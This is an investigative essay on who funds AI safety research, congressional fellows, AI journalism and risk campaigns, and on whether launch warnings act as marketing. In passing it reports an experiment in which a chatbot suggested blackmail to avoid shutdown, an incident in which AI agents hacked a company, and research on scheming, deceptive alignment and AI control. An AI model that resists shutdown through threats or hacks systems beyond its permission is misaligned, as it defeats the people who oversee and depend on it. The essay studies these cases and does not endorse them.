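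Karnofsky went on to lead Open Philanthropy, which became the largest named donor to the institute, known since 2013 as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Open Philanthropy had given $15.9 million by April 2026, according to MIRI's *Top Contributors*. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had given $5.4 million and Thiel's foundation $1.6 million. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* also mentions two anonymous Ethereum investors among the largest donors. Karnofsky's change of position is useful evidence because he was giving out grants rather than receiving them, so they can't explain his conviction. The early donors help explain how Yudkowsky could make a living from his concern about AI, but not why he became concerned.

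### What the 2015 grants paid for

The Future of Life Institute ran the first large competition for grants. In January 2015 it published an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial", and leading researchers from universities and companies signed it. Elon Musk then committed $10 million. The institute's Revathi Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, credits the researchers' agreement with persuading Musk to give. This account is the institute's own publicity, but the order of events supports it. By July the institute had chosen 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants to share about $7 million.

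Open Philanthropy contributed $1.2 million of this and reviewed the results a year and a half later. It judged that eight grants had gone to people and groups in effective altruism who would probably have done similar work anyway. In those cases, the program selected researchers who already held the funder's view. Staff identified nine other projects that looked promising and probably would not have happened without the program.

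The reviewers had also grown more worried about applicants who described their work as AI safety while carrying on with research they had already planned. This distortion is mild, because researchers relabel their work for the money without changing what they do or believe. Anyone who counts papers that mention AI safety will therefore overestimate how many scientists share the donors' fears. The financial incentive was small, however, since many of the projects received around $60,000 a year, which Open Philanthropy thought was less than the cost of one graduate student.

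A single reviewer could make a large difference. Dario Amodei, who was then a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy and co-founded Anthropic six years later, argued for 11 proposals that the panel seemed likely to drop after the first round. Ten of them advanced, and four received grants.

### From one couple's foundation to a billion dollars a year

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. For most of its history, its employees worked mainly as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures", according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name*. Open Philanthropy's spending on technical AI safety rose from $1.2 million in 2015 to $43.2 million in 2017, though $30 million of that was a single grant to OpenAI. It reached $81.7 million in 2021.

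For a few months in 2022 the field had a second very rich patron, Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. His FTX Future Fund made at least $18.7 million in identifiable AI safety grants between February and August, and one estimate puts the total near $32 million. FTX went bankrupt that November, the fund closed, and some recipients had to give money back. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, had received $6.6 million from the fund in July. It also received $10.7 million from Open Philanthropy that year, which made it less dependent on the FTX money.

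Tallinn made up some of the loss. He pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave $18.1 million in 2022 and $42.3 million in 2023, mostly to reduce existential risk from AI.

Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025 to mark its work with a wider group of donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025). According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, its grants for technical AI safety, security and efforts to bring people into the field rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new research organization led by Geoffrey Irving.

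A mid-2026 bulletin for grant seekers compares the main funders. Its figures are best guesses from public information, and some money is counted twice because funders sometimes give through one another.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1,000M | Moskovitz and Tuna |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M | Wealthy donors it advises |
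| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M | Tallinn |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30M | $100M | A Swiss nonprofit that also invests |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $10M | not given | Several donors |
| Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund | $9M | $6M (Manifund only) | Many donors |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Its stake in OpenAI |
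| Lightcone Commons and BlueDot Impact | $0 | $24M | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |
| Total | $554M | $1,780M | |

Coefficient's share of the 2025 total is about 72 percent, or about 70 percent using its own lower figure of $351 million. If the forecasts for 2026 are right, Coefficient's grants will more than double, but its share will fall to about 56 percent, mainly because of funding from Longview and the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation's program also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people, so only part of its money will go to research on catastrophic risk.

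These are shares of the listed funders' money, and total funding for the field may be larger. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving estimated that philanthropists gave $9 billion to $15 billion to limit climate change in 2023, about 20 times what they gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety and security in 2024, as much as the listed funders gave in 2025. Either the estimate is too high or the bulletin omits many donors.

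Funding for the whole field is small compared with the money at the companies it studies. The listed total for 2025 is about one seventieth of the $40 billion that OpenAI set out to raise that April. Even the 2026 forecast is less than a third of the $6 billion share sale in which Anthropic employees sold some of their stock. A researcher who cared only about money would have earned more by joining a lab to help build its products. That weakens the charge that people adopt the cause for profit, but an organization that needs its next grant to survive could still have a financial motive.

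### Depending on one funder

Coefficient says the field relies on it too much. In its 2025 appeal for more funders, it acknowledged that it and Good Ventures had blind spots and had been slow to expand technical research as AI improved. Cari Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research center on philanthropy, that Coefficient had directed more than $200 million from other donors in 2025, a figure that covers all its causes. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* expects about $1 billion for AI in 2026 from Good Ventures alone.

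When one foundation supplies most of the money, work it prefers not to fund can disappear without anyone arguing against it. Coefficient, for example, considers some conservative groups working on AI policy promising but says they may not suit Good Ventures. Think tanks outside the United States have a different difficulty, since some don't want to appear to be under American influence. Even if Good Ventures chooses groups sincerely, its choices can leave the public with a narrower range of voices.

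Grantees may also adjust what they say to please the funder, though this is hard to observe because an organization that drops a criticism leaves no record of it. Critics within the field complain that the largest institutional funders judge most applications for AI governance work without written scoring criteria, and that rejected applicants can't tell what would have succeeded. This uncertainty gives grantees some reason to be cautious, since applicants who have to guess what a funder wants may well assume it wants agreement.

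Coefficient's new speed also gives individual grantmakers more influence. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute. Faster decisions make sense if AI is advancing as quickly as Coefficient believes, but they leave colleagues who doubt that premise less time to object.

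There is some evidence that donors do not suppress criticism outright. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* criticizes the closeness of researchers and donors at length, and states that Coefficient is the magazine's main funder. It reports, for example, that METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, began inside an organization founded by Paul Christiano, who is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient. A funder that punished criticism would have been unlikely to tolerate this article, though one article does not show that every grantee feels equally free to criticize.

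Many grantees protect themselves by refusing to take more than half their money from a single source. With a $10 million budget, such a group must raise at least $5 million elsewhere to accept $5 million from Good Ventures. Each outside dollar therefore lets the group accept up to one more from Good Ventures, which gives smaller donors some influence over which groups can grow. Coefficient has sometimes offered formal matching grants for the same purpose.

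Government money could reduce the dependence further. According to Transformer, American federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Britain has been more willing to fund it, with about $159 million for its AI Security Institute and related programs and $74 million through its research agency ARIA. Canada and Australia have announced smaller programs. But governments have their own priorities, and both the British and American institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025.

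### Whether money came before attention

If donors had manufactured the concern about AI, their grants should have reached each topic before many researchers did. A "genealogy" of the field published in 2026 can be used to test this. Its compiler recorded 323 events from 2005 to mid-2026, added up identifiable grants, and counted preprints (papers posted online before a journal has accepted them) on each topic.

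Whether grants or papers came first differed from topic to topic. Researchers posted about 34 papers on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, in 2020 and 657 in 2025, while the compiler of these figures could find only about $1 million in grants specifically for it. Interpretability had about 37 times as many papers per dollar as the field's average. Funding came first in AI control, where Redwood received $9.4 million from Open Philanthropy in 2021, before its researchers had worked out the formal control agenda that appeared by 2023. Grants for AI governance also grew before the papers did, rising from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023.

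Interpretability complicates the claim that grantmakers steer AI risk research. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm for it "misguided" and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and sympathetic grantmakers. The small amount of identifiable grant money for interpretability makes his explanation about grantmakers harder to believe. But the data exclude what Anthropic and other companies spend on their own researchers, and don't show which topics general grants supported. A student might also choose interpretability because Anthropic is hiring, without applying for a grant.

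The collapse of FTX, a major donor, provides a rough natural experiment, because a field that depended on money should then have shrunk. The genealogy's count of AI safety papers, which includes each paper only once, instead rose from 427 in 2022 to 890 in 2023 and 3,813 in 2025. ChatGPT appeared in the same month that FTX failed and drew far more people to the subject than any donor could have. Other funders also increased their grants. Still, the growth is hard to reconcile with the idea that researchers' interest depended on any one donor.

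The compiler goes too far in concluding that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. Governments account for about $339 million of the $764 million in the compiler's list, or 44 percent, and much of that is multi-year budgets that governments have announced but may not yet have spent. The list also includes only $177 million in individual grants from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) over its entire history, although the organization reports committing $519 million across 2024 and 2025.

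### How a community selects its members

In a 2024 study of the field's "epistemic culture", Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined how the field produces and spreads its ideas through online forums, career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that these have merged overlapping groups, many of them influenced by effective altruism, into one community with shared values and ways of establishing knowledge. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a code of conduct for the field. It draws on the study's account of how heavily the community relies on trust and reputation, and warns of a monoculture.

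Ahmed and colleagues begin with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads about superintelligence, takes career advice and ends up working on language models at a technology company. Nobody pays the student to believe anything, but donors may have paid for the books, the adviser and the training course. These amplified the argument about superintelligence by making the student more likely to encounter it, then selected for people who accepted it by making them more likely to find a job.

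Training programs show how strong the selection can be. Applications to MATS, which pairs beginners with experienced safety researchers, have grown about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. MATS says that 80 percent of its alumni work in AI safety and security. Coefficient supports both MATS and BlueDot Impact, whose online courses had trained more than 4,500 people by late 2025. Someone who thinks catastrophic risk is nonsense is unlikely to apply to either program. A survey of their graduates would therefore reveal very little about what computer scientists in general think, so Grace's survey of conference authors is better evidence.

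Many alignment researchers post their work on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky started, or on the more selective AI Alignment Forum, where new members must first win the trust of existing ones. Publishing quickly is useful in a field that changes every month. But if reviewers, friends, employers and grantmakers all come from the same circle, an error they share may go unnoticed. The publication Transformer quotes researchers who fear that this has happened in the study of scheming, in which an AI secretly works against its developers. They suggest that people who are already worried may read too much into a model's bad behavior. That bias would come from their beliefs rather than their funding, so it could persist even without grants.

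Prizes are a partial exception, because funders have used them to pay for disagreement. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would greatly change its estimates about AI, in either direction. Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest in 2023 for essays that might change its views. One of the six winners argued that deceptive alignment, in which an AI only pretends to share its trainers' goals, was less than 1 percent likely by default. Another argued that an AI trained to imitate people would probably pose no existential danger. A funder that wanted only warnings about AI would have had no reason to reward either essay. However, the contest paid out $225,000, far less than the sums available to people who think the danger is serious.

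The grant records are good evidence that funders selected and amplified certain views. The evidence that funding distorted research is weaker and mostly concerns how researchers labeled their work and which topics they chose. In 2015, for example, some applicants renamed their existing work. There is therefore more reason to discount how many funded researchers agree than to discount what any one of them says.

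### Where the donors' money comes from

Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook and Tallinn made his first at Skype, but both later invested in AI. Fortune (2020) reported that Tallinn's early investment in DeepMind first made him fear that superhuman AI might destroy humanity. Tallinn was already matching donations to the Singularity Institute in December 2010, the year DeepMind began, which suggests that his interests in AI investment and AI risk developed together.

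In May 2021, Anthropic announced its first funding round, which raised $124 million and was led by Tallinn. The other investors included Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Macroscopic Ventures). The four funders connected with these investors supplied about 86 percent of the money in the bulletin's 2025 total. The grants did not necessarily come from Anthropic shares, which were hard to sell at the time. Bankman-Fried was also an investor, and FTX put about $500 million into Anthropic in 2022, many times what the Future Fund gave to AI safety.

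The connection between philanthropic money and AI companies is about to become much closer. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Nearly all of that wealth depends on Anthropic, which investors valued at $380 billion in February 2026 and which filed to sell shares to the public in October. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth similarly depends on OpenAI, of which it held about 26 percent after a restructuring in October 2025.

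Suppose that a founder owns $10 billion in Anthropic shares and gives $8 billion of them to a foundation that spends 5 percent of its assets each year. The foundation would have $400 million a year for grants, as much as the bulletin lists for Coefficient in 2025. If a new law or a serious accident halved the share price, that budget would fall to $200 million. Every group that relied on the grants would therefore have a financial reason to hope that Anthropic did well, including any group that tested Anthropic's models or lobbied for that law. Giving the shares away removes the founder's personal profit from them, but the grants still depend on the company's success until the foundation sells the shares.

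That incentive favors some work on AI risk, but not alarm in general. Donors who hold Anthropic shares gain from research that makes the company's products safer and easier to sell, and could lose if campaigners persuaded governments to stop frontier development. If their investments shape their giving, they will probably give plenty of money to technical research and voluntary safety tests and less to groups that want a halt. Critics who say that philanthropists fund exaggerated fear would have to explain why these donors would fund something that could lower the value of their own shares.

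Tallinn is the clearest case of a donor acting against a financial interest in AI companies. His stated priorities for grants include speed limits on AI development, liability laws, committees with the power to veto projects, and off-switches, any of which could reduce the value of an AI company. Coefficient has awarded Redwood more than $70 million over two years, and Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. This shows that Coefficient is willing to support independent scrutiny of a lab, but OpenAI competes with Anthropic, so supporting equally unwelcome findings about Anthropic would be a harder test.

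In 2025, Coefficient argued for more funders by citing its own blind spots, the political needs of grantees and the size of the risk. It did not discuss Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic. Coefficient is preparing for a possible surge in new donations and wants organizations to expand before it arrives. Those organizations could get used to larger budgets before anyone has settled how to protect their independence. Foundations could reduce their financial stake in AI labs by selling donated shares soon after receiving them and investing the proceeds elsewhere. They could also let people with no stake in a lab choose the grants for groups that evaluate it.

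One writer in the effective altruism community has proposed ways to check within five years whether Anthropic's wealth has captured the field. The writer would be more worried if money from Anthropic shares made up over 40 percent of funding for AI safety nonprofits, and if groups that had called for binding limits on frontier AI grew more slowly than the rest. The writer would be reassured if most of the money came from outside the industry and the groups it supported produced findings that led to binding constraints on Anthropic. Slow growth could also have other causes, such as weak management or a shortage of good campaigners, so a fair comparison would need groups of similar size and quality that make different demands of the labs.

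## Philanthropic money in policy offices, the press and public campaigns

Few voters or legislators read research on AI alignment. The donors who fund that research also pay for advisers in government, reporters in newsrooms and videos on YouTube. These grants draw more criticism than research grants do, partly because people who hear the advice or watch the videos may not know who paid for them.

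### Advisers in Congress and federal agencies

Congressional offices have few staff with technical training, and a 1970 law lets nonprofits pay the salaries of fellows who work in Congress or federal agencies. The Horizon Institute for Public Service uses this law to place people who know about AI and biosecurity. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, "effectively created" Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for its first fellows, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023).

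By October 2023 Horizon was paying more than a dozen AI fellows. The three senators who worked most closely with majority leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license advanced AI, had one who came directly from OpenAI. Others worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

Horizon chooses the fellows. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, told Politico that it does not screen applicants for belief in long-term risk or direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in screening, training or placement. However, it had written in an August 2022 document that the program would consider candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks. The same document said that the program welcomed ideological diversity and required no particular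 worldview. Applicants could get in without agreeing with the funder, but this description would have appealed most to people who already took such risks seriously.

Once fellows arrive, the host office supervises them. Senator Martin Heinrich's spokesperson said his fellow always worked under senior aides. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, wanted a stricter rule, under which fellows would stay away from any issue on which their funder has a policy interest and would not draft laws from which the funder's backers might gain. Open Philanthropy had told applicants to expect to help draft legislation. Stretton's rule would also restrict older programs, such as the one run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science, if their donors had views on policy. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional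 Ethics, asked for full disclosure of who was backing the fellows. That requirement would be easier to apply.

Open Philanthropy also supported think tanks that Congress consults. It gave Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology $97 million in two grants, and gave the RAND Corporation more than $15 million in the spring of 2023. That April, the RAND researcher Jeff Alstott sent allies a plan for licensing advanced AI, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staffers. RAND said its rules prevent funders from influencing its conclusions. Alstott was already well known as an effective altruist, so the funding probably helped him spread his view rather than creating it.

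A follow-up article, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, contains more direct evidence of suppression. An AI and biosecurity researcher in Washington complained that policymakers had skipped the research into whether there is a risk and were absorbing the message through repetition. The researcher insisted on anonymity for fear of losing funding. This is only one unnamed person's account. The fear may have been mistaken, since Open Philanthropy says it supports many people who don't share its concerns, but even a mistaken fear can keep researchers quiet.

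### Reporters and the Tarbell Center

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which Cillian Crosson founded in 2022, trains reporters and pays them to work in newsrooms. It has received about $26 million from 11 funders, according to its page in Manifund's grant database, *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*. Coefficient Giving supplied 89 percent and Jaan Tallinn 8 percent. Fellows spend three months in training and nine at a news organization, according to the center's *Fellowship* page. Time, Bloomberg, the Guardian and NBC News have hosted fellows.

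Tarbell picks the fellows, and editors at the host newsroom direct their work. Crosson told Semafor that Tarbell never directs coverage, assignments or angles, and Coefficient said it is not involved in coverage decisions. People familiar with the arrangements at three of the host companies confirmed that the companies' own editors were in charge (Tani, 2025, *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*).

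These rules protect individual stories, but donors could still influence coverage through the choice of reporters. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism says it judges applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". But in a fundraising appeal, it listed journalists' skepticism about society-wide risks from AI as one reason newsrooms would fail to cover AI urgently enough, and attributed that skepticism largely to unfamiliarity with the evidence. An organization with this view could sincerely mistake a well-informed skeptic for an uninformed applicant.

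In autumn 2025, a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticized it. OpenAI complained to NBC about who had paid the reporter. The Future of Life Institute, one of the groups in the story, was also a Tarbell donor, and NBC quietly added a disclosure. Tani writes that the company was frustrated with the funding, not the reporting. The institute's $150,000 gift is less than 1 percent of what Tarbell has received, so its leverage was probably slight, but readers should have known about it from the start. In its guidance, the American Press Institute asks newsrooms to review any money meant for a single beat, especially when the funder has an interest in related policy.

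The conservative Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed the 2025 fellows' coverage and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent topics. Its examples included chatbots and self-harm, deepfakes, cheating, bigotry in AI models and data centers' energy use. Only one of the angles it listed, models that pursue their own ends while misleading users, is close to the fear that AI will escape human control. The review did not compare the fellows with other technology reporters, who also write about deepfakes and data centers, so it can't show that the money changed the coverage.

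Tarbell is now paying for whole programs. In October 2026 it promised to spend $10 million on AI journalism by the end of 2027, as Tani (2026) first reported in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*. The first grant was $480,000 for Machine Gods, an NPR video podcast by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*. Roose's interest in strange AI behavior was already well known from his February 2023 column about an unsettling conversation with Microsoft's chatbot.

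Funders with other priorities also pay for journalism. OpenAI committed another $10 million, half of it in product credits, to the Lenfest Institute's fellowship program for local news organizations (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*). The Pulitzer Center gives nine journalists up to $25,000 each to investigate surveillance, data centers and other present effects of AI. The center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* accuses large technology companies of "pushing inevitability and extinction narratives". A newsroom that takes any of this money has the same reason to disclose it.

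### Paid videos and the search for a message that works

Campaigners have recently begun to pay for videos aimed at the general public. ControlAI, a British nonprofit that warns about superintelligence, drew just over 8,000 views in total on its own channel in 2025 and early 2026. It reached far more people by paying established creators. One collaboration in 2025 got 1.6 million views, and a sponsored episode of the science program SciShow got 1.8 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month.

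Sponsors choose which creators to pay, with no newsroom editor in between. Their rules on content vary. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week program in Berkeley, required creators to devote 60 percent of their output to AI's effects on society, which could include workplace automation as well as catastrophe. Creators can also take the money without adopting the sponsor's opinion. Hank Green, who made the SciShow episode, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leaned toward thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone.

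Creators have their own reason to sound alarming, because they need viewers. Drew Spartz made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The video flopped at first, but reached 10 million views after Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from deep in Anthropic's paper. A sponsor that pays for reach will tend to reward the more alarming title.

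The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI risk, has tested which warnings might move people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21. The survey tested 18 messages, three each about children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages.

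Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children, and existential risk came last. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, but in the detailed results people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of the six. The test measured only which messages people preferred to the others, so it doesn't show how many would sign a petition after hearing the weakest one, and participants didn't have to take any action. Still, Seismic wants the public to act on AI risk, and it published a result unfavorable to the movement's best-known argument.

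Trippenbach and colleagues recommend that campaigners talk about jobs and children to build support for rules that would also reduce catastrophic risk. Both are real concerns, but a campaigner who follows this advice may emphasize a danger that worries her less than the one she leaves out. This is a mild distortion, and audiences as well as donors create the pressure for it.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

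Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes a newsletter called AI Panic, estimated in Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic* that effective altruist organizations had put half a billion dollars into work on existential risk from AI since 2014. Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy. She used grant databases and the funders' own websites, and left out grants for nearer-term concerns such as fairness, privacy and jobs.

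By November 2025 her figure was more than $1 billion, and David Sacks, then still at the White House, was using it to blame Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of wealthy donors. As evidence that "propaganda money" had changed public opinion, he cited a poll in which 83 percent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States (Roytburg 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*).

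The published grants that Weiss-Blatt drew on pay for laboratories, doctoral students and training courses as well as campaigns, so much of the tally is not propaganda money. The jump from half a billion dollars to over a billion is also due in large part to a single item. In a post saved in *Test Information Space*, Weiss-Blatt explained that two earlier totals, $500 million and $883 million, had omitted $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute, the value of a cryptocurrency gift from Vitalik Buterin in 2021. Adding it gives about $1.17 billion and $1.55 billion, so it makes up 57 percent of the first sum and 43 percent of the second. Money that the institute still holds has not yet been spent on persuading anyone, and money that it passes on to other groups could be counted twice.

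Later tallies are larger still. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a New York Post article about a June 2026 report in which the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, put the network's spending at $5.9 billion. The article also mentions more than $611 million in donations to political candidates and other recipients. Known grants for AI risk work total a small fraction of the $5.9 billion, so the report probably counted donations to other causes, such as global health, which has received far more from Coefficient than AI has.

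Even an accurate total would not show that the money caused the distrust. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 gave the same figures for China and the United States that Sacks cited, along with 40 percent for Canada and 36 percent for the Netherlands. The donors' Washington network is unlikely to explain opinion in the Netherlands. The American figure had also risen by four points since 2022, a period when warnings of extinction were unusually prominent.

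Open Philanthropy replied to Roytburg that AI has "enormous potential" but also poses unprecedented risks, and that leaders across the political spectrum agree. It described the work it supports as thoughtful and nonpartisan. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, objected more directly that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the fears the billionaires talk about.

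Surveys mostly support Adelstein. Seismic polled about 10,000 people in five countries in June 2025 and found that 60 percent worried about AI's effect on relationships and 57 percent about its effect on jobs. Forty-two percent thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33 percent thought they did. Some distrust has local causes and does not depend on foundations. Fortune reported in May 2026 that a Michigan farm town had voted down a giant data center for OpenAI and Oracle, and that construction began weeks later anyway.

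Sacks has a better case on public concern about losing control of AI. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, around 60 percent of people in various polls say they have this concern. The warnings may have contributed to it, along with decades of films about killer robots. But the share has stayed about the same, and one would expect it to rise if spending on the message were steadily creating new fear.

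### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Some critics of the same donors have the opposite worry from Sacks. They fear that the public and Congress will care too little about what AI is already doing. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that a focus on existential danger would steer lawmakers away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. A 2023 editorial in Nature, which *Big bang, low bar* discusses, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". AlgorithmWatch accepts that long-term risks matter but objects to the outsized attention that superintelligence receives.

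In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about existential risk distracts the public from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 people in February, 3,000 in May and 4,800 in June. All were in the United States except for 1,500 in Britain. They had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups would differ only in content. Some people read five headlines and opening passages about existential risk, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

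The table gives the change in ratings among people who read about existential risk, compared with the control group.

| What people rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | no result | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | no result | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | no result | +0.36 | +0.07 |
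| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | no result | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they corrected for the likelihood that some would appear to be confirmed by chance. After the correction, only the two increases in the first row and the February increase in the second were statistically significant. Reading about extinction made people take extinction more seriously and, if anything, made them slightly more worried about AI's capacity for immediate harm. The drop of 0.42 in May, which is the best evidence for distraction, narrowly missed significance, and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. In every group of the June experiment, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

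This is good evidence against one version of the charge, that frightening headlines make ordinary people stop caring about discrimination or lost jobs. But the experiments measured opinion immediately after a single reading, and years of coverage might have a different effect. People can also rate two dangers as serious at once, while senators have limited time and must choose which bills to work on. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, made this argument to Politico. He expected Congress to give AI "one shot" before losing interest.

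Politico showed that people with donor-funded salaries worked in the relevant offices at the relevant time, but not that a privacy or civil rights law would have passed without them. RAND and the Georgetown center both replied that researchers can study the two kinds of harm together. A better test would compare the bills and hearings of offices that hosted a Horizon fellow with those of similar offices that didn't, before and after the fellow arrived. The imbalance in resources is easier to see. Public Citizen, the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups held their own briefing on civil rights and AI in September 2023, but Raji thought their alliance was badly outmatched.

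Donor-funded groups now also draw attention to present harms. Tarbell fellows write about deepfakes, Frame's creators could meet their quota with videos about automation, and Seismic advises campaigners to start with jobs. But Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI & Digital Policy, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the money on both sides has polarized the whole subject, so officials who reject "AI safety" are also slower to respond to AI's effects on civil rights.

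### Whether funders hold campaigners back

People who want to stop AI development have accused the same foundations of funding too little work to raise alarm about AI. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, said in 2023 that many effective altruist institutions would not fund public campaigns for one because they feared losing influence with AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee who put his equity at risk, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many people in the movement may be "too cozy with AI companies" and worried that they were reluctant to propose anything that would hurt the companies very much.

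Open Philanthropy's head of AI policy grants responded to similar complaints in late 2024. The official wrote that outsiders usually guessed wrong about why the foundation had turned someone down, and that some work suited other donors better. Several grantees regularly criticized the leading companies, and some advocated policies that nearly all of those companies opposed. The official thought such criticism was too rare. A colleague then listed examples, but the foundation had to correct the list because a few came from journalists at Vox's Future Perfect, which it had never funded. One critic replied that disagreeing with Open Philanthropy's staff was fairly safe, but that a group could lose its grant for publicly criticizing Moskovitz or Good Ventures. The critic called this a best guess and named no group that had lost money this way.

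The exchange does not settle Elmore's charge, because a foundation can support critics of AI companies and still avoid backing the one demand that would stop the companies' work. Other donors have been less cautious. The Future of Life Institute organized the March 2023 letter that asked laboratories to pause for six months, and after Buterin's gift it had little need for Moskovitz's approval. Campaigners for a pause could therefore seek funding elsewhere, but they had far fewer options than researchers who wanted to make AI models safer.

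Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic makes the suspicion harder to dismiss. He told Politico that any returns would go back into his philanthropy, and that he had invested for the same reason he gives grants, to address the safety of advanced AI. If so, he has no personal profit to protect. But he might still believe that a careful company at the frontier makes everyone safer, and so prefer policies that let Anthropic continue. That belief would put applicants who want a pause at a disadvantage just as surely as greed would, and the grant records would not show which motive was responsible.

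## Warnings of danger as product marketing, from GPT-2 to Claude Mythos

AI companies can publicize a danger without help from donors, because reporters cover the launch of every important model. Two launches dominate the argument about whether such warnings are advertising. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version. In April 2026 Anthropic did much the same with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at hacking. OpenAI warned about fake news and spam, and Anthropic about cyberattacks. Because these dangers were more immediate than extinction, outsiders have been able to compare both warnings with what happened afterwards.

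### From warning to sale

For a warning to sell a model, people who hear it must conclude that the model is powerful. That impression must attract reporters and then buyers, and restrictions on access must make people who are excluded want the model more. If warnings sold models this way, there would be evidence of each step.

| Step | What one would expect to see if it works |
|---|---|
| The warning implies power | Readers who see the warning rate the model as more capable than readers who see only its test scores |
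| Power attracts the press | The model gets more coverage than an equally capable one that came without a warning |
| Power and publicity attract buyers | Sales rise by more than they do after the ordinary launch of an equally good model |
| Restricted access adds scarcity | Customers press to be let in, and the company keeps the limits for longer than safety requires |

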